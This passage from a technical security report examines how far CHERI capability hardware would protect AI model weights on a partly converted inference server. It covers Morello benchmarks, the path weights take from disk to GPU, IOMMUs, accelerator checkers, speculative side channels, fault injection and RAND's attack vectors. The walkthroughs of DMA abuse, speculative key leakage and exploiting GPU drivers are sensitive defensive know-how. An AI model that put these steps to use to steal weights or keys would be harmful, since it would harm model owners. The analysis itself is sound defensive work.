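| llama.cpp, generating text | 477.93 s | 483.79 s | 484.11 s | +1.3% | 0.2% |
| llama.cpp, matrix multiplication only | 126.31 s | 124.57 s | 124.61 s | −1.3% | 0.1% |
| SQLite database | 18.18 s | 28.24 s | 29.30 s | +61% | 50% |
| XML converter (xalancbmk) | 53.59 s | 77.95 s | 109.07 s | +104% | 81% |
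| QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter | 22.51 s | No result | 59.87 s | +166% | 57% |

The last column explains much of the difference. Model weights are numbers, so they stay the same size when pointers double in size. llama.cpp reads long runs of them in order and rarely loads a pointer. SQLite and QuickJS load pointers constantly, so their data takes up more space and less of it fits in the processor's caches.

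Morello's design adds to the slowdown. Its branch predictor does not track changes to the PCC's bounds, so the processor often stalls when a program calls from one library into another. For the XML converter, the benchmark build cut the slowdown from 104% to 45%. A better processor could avoid those stalls, but it would still have to handle larger pointers.

The llama.cpp result shows that a complete inference program can run in pure-capability mode with almost no loss of speed if the model runs on the CPU. An operator who served small models this way could avoid the closed GPU libraries.

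These tests are much less informative about a GPU server. The Morello chip includes a GPU, but the tests ran entirely on the CPU. On a GPU server, the accelerator does the matrix multiplication, which CHERI barely slowed in these tests. The CPU handles requests, runs Python, manages memory and sends work to the GPU. Those tasks use many more pointers, so their slowdown might be closer to that of QuickJS.

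Clients might not notice even a large CPU slowdown, because the CPU and GPU can work at the same time. Suppose each step of the model takes the GPU 20 ms, while the CPU spends 5 ms preparing the next step. If the CPU work slowed as much as QuickJS did, it would take about 13 ms, and each step would still take 20 ms. But if the CPU work took 10 ms to begin with, it would grow to about 27 ms, and each step would take about a third longer.

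### Does AI change the forecast?

Many of the defence teams' obstacles were shortages of labour and expertise, and AI models can now supply a lot of both. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. A model that can reason about every memory access in a compiled library could probably also find the pointer assumptions that break a CHERI port, though this project did not involve CHERI.

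The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a formal statement that no input could crash the program, then proved it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzz testing had missed.

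A library with a no-crash proof needs CHERI's bounds checks less. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An 80 GB weights file far exceeds that limit. Each proof also applies to one compiled program, so a pure-capability build of the same library would need a new proof.

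AI could also rewrite the code in a safer language. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's project produced a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, with a tool to check its correctness. A replacement for the standard interpreter would also have to support the compiled libraries that PyTorch needs.

*Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026), a talk by a memory-safety engineer at Google, describes two futures. In one, AI progress levels off, nobody can rewrite most open-source C and C++, and CHERI's main value is to protect that old code. In the other, AI makes a "great rewrite" possible, perhaps bringing the end of the transition forward from around 2060 to 2035. Rebert marks both dates with a question mark.

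Progress since then makes the second future look more likely. In August 2025, Shaw doubted that AI could reliably translate every kind of C program, but a model that can also prove properties of its translation weakens that objection. Even after a great rewrite, Rebert expects CHERI to be useful for JIT compilers, operating systems, firmware, and the places where safe languages call the remaining C and C++, all of which are present on a machine learning host.

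Neither future solves the problem of closed binaries. Rebert describes CHERI as a way to protect code that a company does not own and cannot change. That works for an open-source library, which the company can recompile without changes, but not for CUDA, because the company does not have the source code. An AI model might find bugs in the binary, but NVIDIA would still have to issue the corrected version.

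A model might instead write an open replacement for the closed libraries. That would require detailed knowledge of how the GPU works, and matching the speed of NVIDIA's maths libraries would itself be a large task. NVIDIA publishes some hardware documentation for the developers of a community driver, but describes this help as modest in its forum reply.

NVIDIA has the source code, so AI could make a port much cheaper for it too, but it has no reason to do the work while nobody sells a CHERI server processor. If such a processor used RISC-V, CUDA libraries for x86 or Arm would not run on it even in legacy mode, and NVIDIA would have to produce a new build anyway. That would be the best time for a large customer to ask for a pure-capability version.

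## Where do plaintext weights leave capability protection?

Even if NVIDIA supplied pure-capability versions of its libraries, CHERI would not protect the weights all the way to the GPU. A capability limits the memory that CPU instructions can access through one pointer. Once a device, another program or a file has its own copy of the weights, the original capability's bounds do not apply to that copy.

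### The path from disk to accelerator

Suppose a pure-capability loader decrypts the weights into memory it shares with a legacy worker, the process that contains the GPU libraries. The host has no trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the operating system outside it cannot read. The worker uses a pinned buffer, memory that the kernel keeps at fixed physical addresses during a transfer. The GPU fetches the weights from this buffer by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without CPU instructions.

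Nobody appears to have traced this path on a CHERI machine, so the last column is an inference. The kernel can read the weights anywhere in host memory, so the table lists only what else can read them.

| Step | What else can read the weights | Does a capability check apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | Any program that has both the file and the key | Only to the key, while it is in memory |
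| Decryption | The loader | Yes, the bounds of the loader's own pointers |
| Host memory or page cache | The loader; any program allowed to open the file, if the cache holds plaintext | Yes in the loader; not to a permitted read of the file |
| Pinned transfer buffer | The loader and all code in the worker | The buffer's bounds in the loader; only the DDC in the worker |
| DMA | The GPU, and any other device that can reach the buffer | No |
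| Accelerator memory | Programs and firmware on the GPU; the worker, by asking for a copy | No |

Linux keeps recently read file data in spare memory called the page cache. With full-disk encryption, the kernel decrypts each block as it reads it, so the page cache holds plaintext. Any program with permission to open the file can read the weights with an ordinary system call. If the loader decrypts the file itself, the page cache holds only ciphertext.

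An attacker who gets the decryption key and the encrypted file can recover the weights without reading them from memory. CHERI is well suited to protecting the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a capability to it can have exact bounds, and only the decryption code needs that capability.

### What a 2 GB buffer exposes

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each and divided equally among 16 accelerators. Each accelerator holds 62.5 GB. If the host sends that share through a 2 GB buffer, it has to use the buffer 32 times.

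At any moment, the buffer holds at most 3.2% of one accelerator's share of the weights, or 0.2% of the model. A bug like Heartbleed would probably expose only fragments. But code that can read the buffer throughout the load obtains all 62.5 GB of that share, and code that can read the buffers for all 16 accelerators obtains the whole model.

If the link to the accelerator carries 25 GB/s, each fill takes 80 milliseconds and the whole load takes 2.5 seconds. An attacker who can only read host memory must therefore be ready when the load starts, or cause another load. Crashing the worker would force a reload, so an attacker who can trigger a crash could choose when the weights pass through the buffer.

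GPU libraries provide functions for copying data back from the accelerator. An attacker who can run code in the worker could use them to retrieve the weights at any time, not only during a load.

The load also leaves 2 GB of weights in the buffer unless the worker erases them, because the last fill overwrites only a quarter of it. A plaintext page cache would be much worse. If a host has eight of the 16 accelerators and enough spare memory, all 500 GB that it loaded could stay in the cache long afterwards.

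### The driver receives an address without bounds

To start a transfer, a program gives the driver the buffer's address and length, often in a structure passed with an `ioctl` system call. Linux's conventions make it hard to send a capability this way. In a May 2026 code review, a kernel developer who signs as Arnd advised against putting pointers in such structures. Under the proposed fix, the driver would read the address from a 64-bit integer field instead.

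This advice is sensible for ordinary processors, because pointers differ in size between 32-bit and 64-bit programs. But a capability does not fit in the 64-bit field, so a pure-capability program can store only the address there. To keep the bounds, developers would have to widen the field and add a conversion for old programs. Arm's Brodsky wrote a guide to the changes that Linux drivers most often need to support pure-capability programs.

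Losing the bounds matters when a length is wrong. In the earlier example of a server that asked the kernel to send 1 MiB from a 64 KiB buffer, the capability's bounds stopped the read. A driver that receives only an integer has no bounds to enforce. The kernel can check only that the process has memory at those addresses, so a network card would also send any weights that follow the buffer.

As Markettos, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Position Paper*, ordinary devices cannot use capabilities, so drivers give them integer addresses. Even a fully converted driver therefore has to drop the bounds before the transfer begins. The CPU's capabilities can provide one last check in the driver, just before it does so.

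### Devices that read memory themselves

During DMA, the device chooses the addresses and sends its requests to memory without going through the CPU's capability checks. Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues write in *Thunderclap* that the device can read and write all of system memory if nothing else restricts it.

CHERI hardware can stop a device from forging capabilities. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accelerator on Morello cannot write a valid capability to memory. In the *Position Paper* design, any write by a device clears the tags of the capabilities it overwrites. This protects the capabilities but not the data they point to, so it does not stop a device from reading weights.

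An attacker may be able to take over a device remotely. Markettos and colleagues describe how an attacker could hijack an iPhone's Wi-Fi controller with malformed packets, then use it against the main processor. A device can also leak data while working normally. In another of their examples, a malicious program asks a storage controller to save a block of memory that the program cannot read, then reads the saved file. On a model server, that block could contain weights.

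An attacker who controls a compartment that can program a device may be able to get weights out the same way. Ferraro and colleagues confined network software on Morello, as described earlier. Doku, Laughton and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAPIO* that the network compartment could still reach all of the network card's registers. An attacker who took over that compartment could not read weights outside it directly, but might be able to make the card read them and send them out, unless something else restricted the card.

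Page tables cannot easily prevent this, because a card's harmless status registers often share a 4 KiB page with the registers that control DMA. CAPIO gives a program a separate capability for each register it may use, even if the register is only four bytes long. The program can also edit the records that describe each transfer, except for the memory address. Only the kernel can set the address, because a program that controlled it could reach all physical memory.

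The researchers tested CAPIO on a Morello board with an ordinary Intel network card. Round-trip times were up to 46% shorter than when every packet went through the kernel. However, the design needs a pure-capability kernel, and the prototype's kernel sets up most DMA addresses in advance. Doku and colleagues say devices that receive new addresses during operation, such as NVMe drives, would need a different approach, perhaps with an IOMMU. The same is probably true of GPUs.

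### What an IOMMU limits

An IOMMU limits which pages of host memory a device can access. It uses page tables, as the CPU does, but normally has a separate table for each device. To prepare a transfer, the kernel maps the buffer's pages for the GPU and gives the GPU the resulting addresses. When the GPU uses one of these addresses, the IOMMU looks up the page, checks the permissions, and either forwards the request to the right physical address or blocks it. If the kernel has mapped the buffer only for the GPU, a hijacked network card cannot read it.

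Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *End-to-End Implementation of IOMMU-Based DMA Isolation*, tested an IOMMU with NVDLA, an AI accelerator, on a 100 MHz prototype running Linux. The IOMMU blocked and reported all four kinds of faulty access they tried: an address with no mapping, an operation without permission, the wrong device identity, and a translation the kernel had already cancelled.

Running a small image-recognition network took 41.7% longer with the IOMMU, while running the much larger ResNet-50 took 1.05% longer. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small network's frequent short transfers. If a host loads weights through one large, reused buffer, its slowdown should be closer to ResNet-50's, though the IOMMU in their study could cache only four address translations and a server's would hold far more.

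An IOMMU leaves several gaps. One is that it protects memory only in units of 4 KiB or larger (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2025, *De/centralized capabilities for DMA protection*). This hardly affects a 2 GB buffer of weights, which fills whole pages, but small objects are more exposed. If the kernel maps a 4 KiB page for the network card because it contains a 1,500-byte packet, the card can also read the other 2,596 bytes, which might include a decryption key.

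Shared mappings could expose the weights themselves. If several devices share a translation table, they can all access any memory that the kernel maps for one of them. An operating system can also let a device use a process's own page tables. This lets the CPU and the device use the same addresses, but it gives the device access to much more than one buffer.

GPU programs can have similarly wide access. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA compiler, nvc++, that lets GPU code read the memory of the CPU process that started it. A wrong index in that code could reach other data in the process, such as another client's request, and the CPU's capabilities would not limit that access.

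A network card may also be able to read a page after the kernel cancels its mapping. The IOMMU caches recent translations, and removing one can be slow, so kernels usually do it some time after cancelling the mapping. If the kernel reuses a network buffer's page for weights in the meantime, the card can still read them. Looking up a translation that is not in the cache can take up to six memory accesses. Markettos and colleagues suspect that this kind of overhead explains why operating systems have often not used the IOMMU fully.

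The IOMMU also depends on the kernel, which writes its tables. An attacker who takes over the kernel could map the weights for any device.

### CapChecker: capabilities for an accelerator's requests

Cheng and colleagues designed CapChecker, a hardware unit between an accelerator and memory that checks each request against a capability from the CPU. The accelerator itself needs no changes. A task runs as follows:

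1. The driver allocates a buffer for the task and gives the accelerator its address.
2. The CPU sends the buffer's capability to CapChecker over a separate connection that the accelerator cannot use.
3. CapChecker checks the tag and stores the capability in a table, along with a task number and a buffer number.
4. When the accelerator requests memory, CapChecker finds the matching capability and checks its bounds and permissions.
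5. If the request is valid, it goes on to memory. Otherwise, CapChecker blocks it and informs the CPU.
6. When the task ends, the driver removes the capabilities from the table. If an error occurred, it also erases the buffers.

The protection depends on whether CapChecker can identify the buffer each request is intended for. Suppose an accelerator multiplies matrices A and B, which are next to each other in memory. If it reads past the end of A, it reaches a valid address in B. CapChecker can detect this error if each matrix has a separate connection, because the request for an address in B arrives on A's connection. If all requests share one connection, the driver has to put the buffer number in the top bits of the address, where an error in the accelerator could change it. CapChecker can then guarantee separation only between tasks, not between buffers of the same task.

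In hardware simulations of 19 benchmark programs, each with its own accelerator design, CapChecker slowed execution by 1.4% on average. One very short program took 30% longer, 5,020 cycles instead of 3,863. CapChecker added about 15% to the circuit area in a version laid out for a reprogrammable chip.

The largest buffer in these tests was about 67 KB, far smaller than a 2 GB transfer buffer. But the number of entries in CapChecker's table depends on the number of buffers, not their size, so a 2 GB buffer would need one of the prototype's 256 entries. An IOMMU needs about 488,000 entries for the same buffer with 4 KiB pages, or about 950 with 2 MiB pages.

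For most machine learning hosts, CapChecker's main limitation is that it excludes GPUs and Google's TPUs. The design depends on the CPU allocating all the memory an accelerator uses, but GPUs and TPUs can manage memory themselves. The researchers say that some other AI accelerators, including those from Cerebras and Tenstorrent, do meet this condition. CapChecker also depends on the kernel and drivers being trustworthy, so it would not help against an attacker who has taken over either.

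Cheng (2026), in *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization*, a set of slides from April 2026, still lists dynamic memory management as future work.

### Capabilities inside the GPU

Naylor and colleagues argue that a checker outside a GPU would give quite limited protection. It could not determine which capability should apply to each request, so it would have to accept any address that at least one capability covered. It also could not check accesses to memory inside the GPU.

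Researchers have put capabilities inside a small open-source GPU. A GPU has very many registers, and capabilities double their size. But threads that run together usually work on the same array, so their capabilities have the same bounds and permissions, and the GPU can store these once for the whole group. This cut the extra register storage from 103% to 14%, and the researchers expect that compiler changes could reduce it to 7%.

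The 14 benchmark programs ran 1.6% slower on average and needed only recompiling. The GPU and its host CPU could also exchange capabilities through main memory, so a buffer would keep its bounds when transferred between them, unlike on an ordinary host.

| Protection | Smallest unit protected | Tested on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | A page, usually 4 KiB | One AI accelerator, two networks | 1.05% and 41.7% |
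| CapChecker | A buffer, if the accelerator identifies it | 19 small accelerators, in simulation | 1.4% on average |
| Capabilities inside the GPU | An object | A small prototype GPU | 1.6% on average |

Only IOMMUs are standard equipment on servers. The prototype GPU has one processor block, compared with 128 in NVIDIA's GA100 design. It uses 32-bit addresses, which cover only 4 GiB, so a GPU with 62.5 GB of weights would need larger capabilities and more storage for them. The tests covered out-of-bounds accesses but not the use of freed memory. As with the CUDA libraries, an operator would need the GPU's manufacturer to make this change.

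### Copies outside the main path

During training, the operator regularly saves the weights in checkpoints so that training can resume after a failure. Each time, the weights travel from the accelerator through host memory to a file, which gives an attacker who can read the transfer buffer another chance to copy the model. The loader's capabilities do not protect the file, so the host needs to encrypt the weights before writing them. A host that only serves a finished model does not need to save checkpoints.

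When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory, including any plaintext weights, to a file for debugging. These crash dumps could be a particular problem on a CHERI host, because a pure-capability program crashes on memory errors that an ordinary program might survive. The exception that stops a leak to the client could therefore cause the system to write the weights to disk. The operator can turn these dumps off, and on Linux a program can exclude chosen memory from its own dump. A kernel crash dump needs separate settings, because it may contain memory from every process.

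The kernel may also swap pages out to disk when memory runs short. It cannot swap out a pinned buffer, but it may swap out the ordinary memory in which the loader decrypts the weights. To keep plaintext weights off the disk, the loader can lock that memory in place, or the operator can disable or encrypt swap.

A debugger with the right permissions can read weights in another process's memory through the kernel. The kernel uses its own access rights for the read, so the bounds on that process's pointers don't limit the debugger. On a production host, the operator can forbid one process from debugging another. Hardware debugging needs separate protection because debug mode on the X730 turns off every CHERI check.

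Some systems, such as those using NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, avoid the host buffer by letting a drive send data straight to GPU memory. Software on the CPU then has no buffer to read, but the CPU's capabilities don't check the transfer either. If the drive decrypts the data, plaintext weights cross the bus, and the drive's firmware can read them. If host software normally decrypts the data, the GPU receives ciphertext, and either the GPU has to decrypt it or the host has to bring the weights back through its own memory.

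## Which attacks on the weights would a partly converted host stop?

Suppose an operator converts a model server as far as seems practical. The network services, the serving front end and the core of the kernel become pure-capability code, while the GPU driver, runtime and maths libraries stay legacy. The front end passes tokens to a separate legacy worker process, which holds the 80 GB of plaintext weights. A legacy monitoring program on the same host reads the GPU's temperature through NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

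The GPU driver runs inside the kernel. Its integer pointers work only if the kernel sets a DDC that covers kernel memory whenever driver code runs, so a bug in the driver could reach everything the kernel can reach. Nobody appears to have built this combination, so the results in the table are inferences from the evidence on each part.

| Attack | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error in request parsing | Stopped, with some exceptions | The parser's pointers have bounds |
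| Poisoned library | Narrowed in the front end, untouched in the worker | Any code in the worker can read the weights |
| Privilege escalation through the kernel | Narrowed | The kernel core checks bounds but has no revocation |
| Exploit of the GPU driver | Untouched | The DDC is the only limit on the driver's accesses |
| Malicious device | Untouched | Devices bypass the CPU's capability checks |
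| Stolen administrator credentials | Untouched | The system permits everything the thief does |
| Insider | Untouched | The system permits everything the insider does |
| Side channels | Untouched | Capability checks do not hide timing |
| Hardware faults | Untouched | A fault can alter a capability or skip a check |

### A malformed request

Memory errors in network code remain common. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) describes a buffer overflow that could let an attacker run code on switches that use Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's network operating system. The bug is in the code that handles LLDP, a protocol that neighbouring devices use to exchange information about their links.

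If a pure-capability service on the model server had the same kind of bug, the attacker could crash the service but not take control of it. On CheriBSD, though not yet on Linux, revocation would also stop most attacks that reuse freed heap memory.

Some errors would still get through. The front end could send leftover data from a reused buffer, but that data would be other clients' requests, because the front end never holds the weights. It could also pass bad input to the worker, which uses each token's number to find a row in a table of weights. If the table has 200,000 rows and the front end passes on token number 5,000,000, a legacy worker that does not check the number will read far outside the table. The worker can prevent this with one comparison per token.

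### A poisoned library

The research organisation RAND (2024) lists ways to steal model weights in a report based partly on interviews with 32 experts. In one example, an attacker replaced torchtriton, a component of PyTorch's prerelease packages for Linux, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

On the example host, PyTorch runs in the worker, so a package like this would start in the same process as the weights. It could read them with ordinary loads, without exploiting a memory error. The operator could slow the theft by blocking the worker's network access, so that the package had to hide the weights in replies, but that defence works equally well without CHERI.

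A poisoned library in the front end would have no direct access to the weights, so it would need to attack the worker or the kernel to reach them. A library compartment could limit what the library could read in the rest of the front-end process, although the attacks on CheriBSD's compartments show that it might still find secrets there.

### The kernel and the GPU driver

An attacker who takes over the monitoring program can try to escalate privileges through system calls. A pure-capability kernel core would block some of these attempts, but the attacker could target the GPU driver instead, which the monitoring program has to use.

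NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin gives an idea of the flaws that attacker might find. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 in the driver and related software, and gives each a severity code that includes the risk to confidential data. The table groups them by class, and its last column is an inference about what would happen if the operator did recompile the driver for CHERI.

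| Class of flaw | Flaws | High risk to confidential data | Would a pure-capability driver stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Use after free, in the Linux driver | 1 | 1 | Only with kernel revocation |
| Use after free, in stack memory | 1 | 1 | Probably not, because revocation covers the heap |
| Race condition or locking error | 4 | 1 (Windows only) | Probably not |
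| Missing or incorrect permission | 2 | 1 | No |
| Poor input checking | 2 | 0 | Depends on what the bad input causes |
| Unsafe default setting | 1 | 0 | No |

Six of the 15 flaws are clearly memory errors, including five of the seven that pose a high risk to confidential data. A pure-capability driver would stop three of the seven today, and probably four if the kernel had revocation for its heap. On the example host the driver is legacy code, so CHERI would stop none of the seven.

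Official records confirm several of these classes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* lists the use-after-free in the Linux driver, and *CVE-2026-24193* (2026) lists an out-of-bounds write that could let an attacker run code. The vulnerability database GCVE lists a flaw in the kernel part of the Windows and Linux drivers that gives users improper access to GPU resources. Cybersecurity Help classes it as a missing permission check, which bounds checking would not fix.

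The May bulletin was small compared with NVIDIA's disclosure on 30 September 2026, which listed 98 vulnerabilities in its GPU display drivers. NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and 35 medium, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. The flaws again included out-of-bounds accesses and use after free, along with access-control errors. Some were in firmware, which may run on the GPU itself, where CHERI could not protect it.

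Cybersecurity Help classifies all 15 of the May flaws as local in its severity codes, so an attacker would normally need to be running code on the host already. The front end doesn't need the GPU, and the operator can block its access to the driver with ordinary file permissions. The worker does need the driver, but an attacker who controls the worker already has its weights. The driver matters most on hosts that run other programs with GPU access, such as the monitoring program, or that run several models belonging to different customers.

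An attacker on such a host may not need the driver either. RAND describes LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability made public in January 2024. It let one process read data that another had left in the GPU's memory, possibly including weights. CPU capabilities would not have applied to those reads.

### Devices, credentials and insiders

DMA bypasses the CPU's capability checks, so a pure-capability kernel helps against a malicious device only if the device exploits a memory error in a converted driver. Other hardware attacks don't involve memory errors. RAND mentions, for example, a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

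Someone who logs in with an administrator's stolen password can copy the weights file with the system's own tools. Every pointer those tools use is valid, so CHERI has nothing to detect. RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people access to all the relevant encryption keys for emergencies or legal requests. An attacker with access to one of these accounts could decrypt the weights without exploiting any software.

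CHERI might occasionally stop the theft of a password, because its bounds checks would prevent a memory error in a login service from leaking one. But thieves have easier methods. RAND reports that an attacker breached Uber in 2022 using only targeted phishing, and that the NotPetya malware collected passwords from memory with a program called mimikatz.

An insider who works with the weights may already have access to them. RAND found that experts disagreed about many advanced attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Researchers may also keep copies of the weights on machines less secure than the model server, and converting the server would not protect those copies.

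### What timing can reveal

Capabilities limit which addresses a program can use, but an attacker may be able to learn those addresses by timing the program. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to extract a whole model through a side channel, because models are large and these channels are slow. An encryption key is a much better target. At 10 KB a second, a channel would take about three months to leak 80 GB of weights, but about 3 milliseconds to leak a 32-byte key.

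Cryptographic code usually protects keys from timing attacks by being "constant-time", which means that neither its branches nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret. Speculative execution can defeat this precaution. Song, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *SCHERI*, show how this can happen on a CHERI processor:

1. A function loads a secret from the stack into a register, then calls another function.
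2. The attacker has trained the processor to mispredict where that call will return. The processor guesses wrongly and starts executing other code.
3. That code adds the secret to an address and loads from the result.
4. The processor notices the mistake and discards the work, but the load has already changed the contents of the cache.
5. The attacker times later memory accesses to find out which address the code used, and so learns something about the secret.

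Every load in this example can go through a valid capability and stay within its bounds. The attack therefore works even on a processor that obeys the Capability Speculation Contract, an earlier proposal under which speculative accesses may use only capabilities that the program holds or could load. The contract does prevent a hostile compartment from speculatively reading memory outside its own area. At least one CHERI prototype violated it, and researchers built a working attack that exploited the violation.

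Another proposal, BLACKOUT, marks capabilities that refer to secrets. The processor tracks any value loaded through a marked capability and blocks its use as an address or to decide a branch. However, programs keep both secret and public data on the stack, and BLACKOUT leaves the stack's capability unmarked. Song and colleagues found five ways to reach secret data without its mark and demonstrated two of them on the prototype.

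Their own design, SCHERI, reverses the default by treating everything loaded through the stack capability as secret unless the processor has marked it as public. They proved that, in their formal model, code that is constant-time without speculation stays constant-time under speculation. The model excludes measurements of power consumption, and the proof covers a design rather than a chip an operator could buy.

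A future CHERI processor with this protection could make the loader's decryption code much safer. It would add little protection for the worker on the example host, where legacy libraries can read the weights directly.

### Faults in the hardware

CHERI's guarantees depend on the hardware storing capabilities correctly and performing every check. *CHERI under Fault Injection* tested what happens when the hardware fails to do so, using an emulator running pure-capability programs. One kind of fault flipped bits in a stored capability, and another made the processor skip the check on a memory write.

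All four types of attack succeeded with one or two precisely placed faults. In one case, widening a buffer's bounds made an old overflow in the ProFTPD file server exploitable again. In another, a fault in the bitmap that records freed memory let a program keep using an object after freeing it. Redirecting a program's execution was somewhat harder, because the attacker had to supply a valid code capability or use a second fault to restore a tag.

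An emulator can change exactly the right bit at the right moment, so real attacks would probably need many more attempts. CHERI's designers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they aim to stop. But an attacker might cause some faults remotely with a technique such as Rowhammer, in which software accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Error-correcting memory would help if it also covered the tags. The thesis proposes adding authentication codes to capabilities and performing important checks twice.

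On a partly converted host, an attacker who can cause faults gains little by targeting capabilities. The worker's integer pointers have no individual bounds, so an ordinary memory error in the worker already reaches the weights.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

The first table covers only nine attacks. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and most of them don't involve memory safety. The counts in the last two columns below are rough estimates based on RAND's descriptions.

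| RAND's category | Vectors | The attack can itself be a memory error | A memory error may be one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 1 |
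| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **38** | **6** | **4** |

The six direct cases are the four ways of exploiting software vulnerabilities, plus vulnerabilities in access control software and in machine learning software. The other four are privilege escalation after an initial break-in, prompts crafted to make a model run code, malware that crosses into isolated networks, and devices that an intruder plants. So about 16% of the vectors can be memory errors, and about 26% could involve them.

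Even the six include many attacks that CHERI would not stop. RAND's examples of unpatched vulnerabilities include two that require no memory error: BREACH, which exploits the combination of compression and encryption on the web, and downgrade attacks, which force a system to use an old, insecure version of a protocol.

A count of attack vectors doesn't measure how often attackers use each one. Software vulnerabilities are probably exploited far more often than armed break-ins, for example, and attackers can exploit them from another country. But RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect an organisation from the others. An attacker who cannot exploit the front end may send its administrator a phishing email instead.

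### How many bugs would the conversion block?

In a simple model, converting part of the host's software to CHERI stops a share *f* × *b* of its exploitable bugs, where *f* is the share of those bugs that lie in converted code and *b* is the share of the bugs in converted code that CHERI blocks.

The Utah study of kernel vulnerabilities suggests a *b* of 0.61 with revocation and 0.35 without it. Nobody has measured *f* for a machine learning host, so the 0.6 used here is only an illustration. If *f* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.61, the conversion would stop 0.6 × 0.61 = 36.6% of the bugs.

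An attacker needs only one bug that works. If the attacker holds *n* independent bugs, the chance that CHERI blocks them all is (*f* × *b*)ⁿ.

| *f* | *b* | Bugs blocked | Chance of blocking both of 2 | Chance of blocking all of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 21% | 4.4% | 0.00002% |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 36.6% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |

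Even a fully converted host would almost certainly fail to block every one of ten bugs. CHERI would need to stop 93% of bugs to have an even chance of doing so.

RAND similarly distinguishes attackers who hold two zero-days from those who hold 50. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's supplier does not yet know about. RAND thinks monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker with a few zero-days but may fail against one with many. It expects capable states to have large supplies. China, for example, requires researchers to report vulnerabilities to the state before they tell the supplier.

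### Where the model fails

The values of *b* come from kernels, but much of the converted code on the example host is in ordinary programs. For such programs, the studies described earlier suggest 43% for the KDE desktop and 93% for tcpdump, where compartments also helped. Request parsing is more like tcpdump's work than KDE's, so *b* might be well above 0.61 in the front end.

Some bugs are also more useful to an attacker than others. A remote bug that gives control of the front end is more useful than a local bug that crashes the kernel. Attackers also don't pick bugs at random. Anyone who knows that the GPU driver is legacy code can look for bugs there, where *f* is zero. The conversion might do almost nothing to stop an attacker who can reach the driver, whatever the average across the host.

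Many attacks need several bugs in sequence, which helps the operator, who has to block only one stage. Suppose a remote attacker must exploit network-facing code and then the kernel or GPU driver, and holds five bugs for each stage. If the operator has converted 60% of the code at both stages, the chance that CHERI blocks all five bugs in at least one stage is 1.3%, again with *b* at 0.61. If the operator has instead converted all of the network-facing code and nothing else, the chance is 8.4%, even though this covers only half of the bugs.

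That second figure depends heavily on *b*. At KDE's 43% it would be 1.5%, and at tcpdump's 93% it would be about 70%.

The model also assumes that the attacker can fail without consequence. In practice, a blocked attack usually crashes a program, and the operator might investigate. If the operator shut the attacker out after the first crash, the first bug the attacker tried would have to work. With 36.6% of bugs blocked, it would work 63.4% of the time, no matter how many other bugs the attacker had.

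A well-resourced attacker could avoid most of this risk by testing each exploit on a CHERI board or emulator first. The operator would also have to tell attacks apart from ordinary crashes. *CHERI under Fault Injection* cites a Mozilla engineer's finding that memory bit flips might have caused about 25,000 of roughly 470,000 crash reports in one week. Servers with error-correcting memory should have fewer such crashes, but pure-capability programs will also crash on harmless bugs that nobody noticed before.

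### The best case for converting part of a host

The ten-bug calculation is a harsh test because CHERI passes only if it stops every bug. Partial adoption could still make attacks more expensive. If CHERI blocks 61% of the bugs in the front end, an attacker has to find about 2.6 bugs for each one that works. RAND puts the market price of a zero-day between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so at the top price a working exploit would cost about $6.4 million.

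A rich state could afford that, and RAND points out that such attackers reuse their exploits, which lowers the cost of each operation. The increase would matter more to criminal groups and smaller states.

Bounds checks also work against bugs that nobody has reported. RAND cites a median of five years between when an exploit developer discovers a zero-day and when an outsider does. A pure-capability parser is protected from the start, including during those years, when a software update cannot help.

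The strongest argument for partial adoption is that it could close off remote entry points. Most of the GPU driver flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has a foothold on the host. A memory error in network-facing code is one of the main ways to get one without tricking or recruiting an employee. Converting the front end therefore gives the legacy driver behind it some protection, as long as the attacker has no other way in.

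### What to convert first

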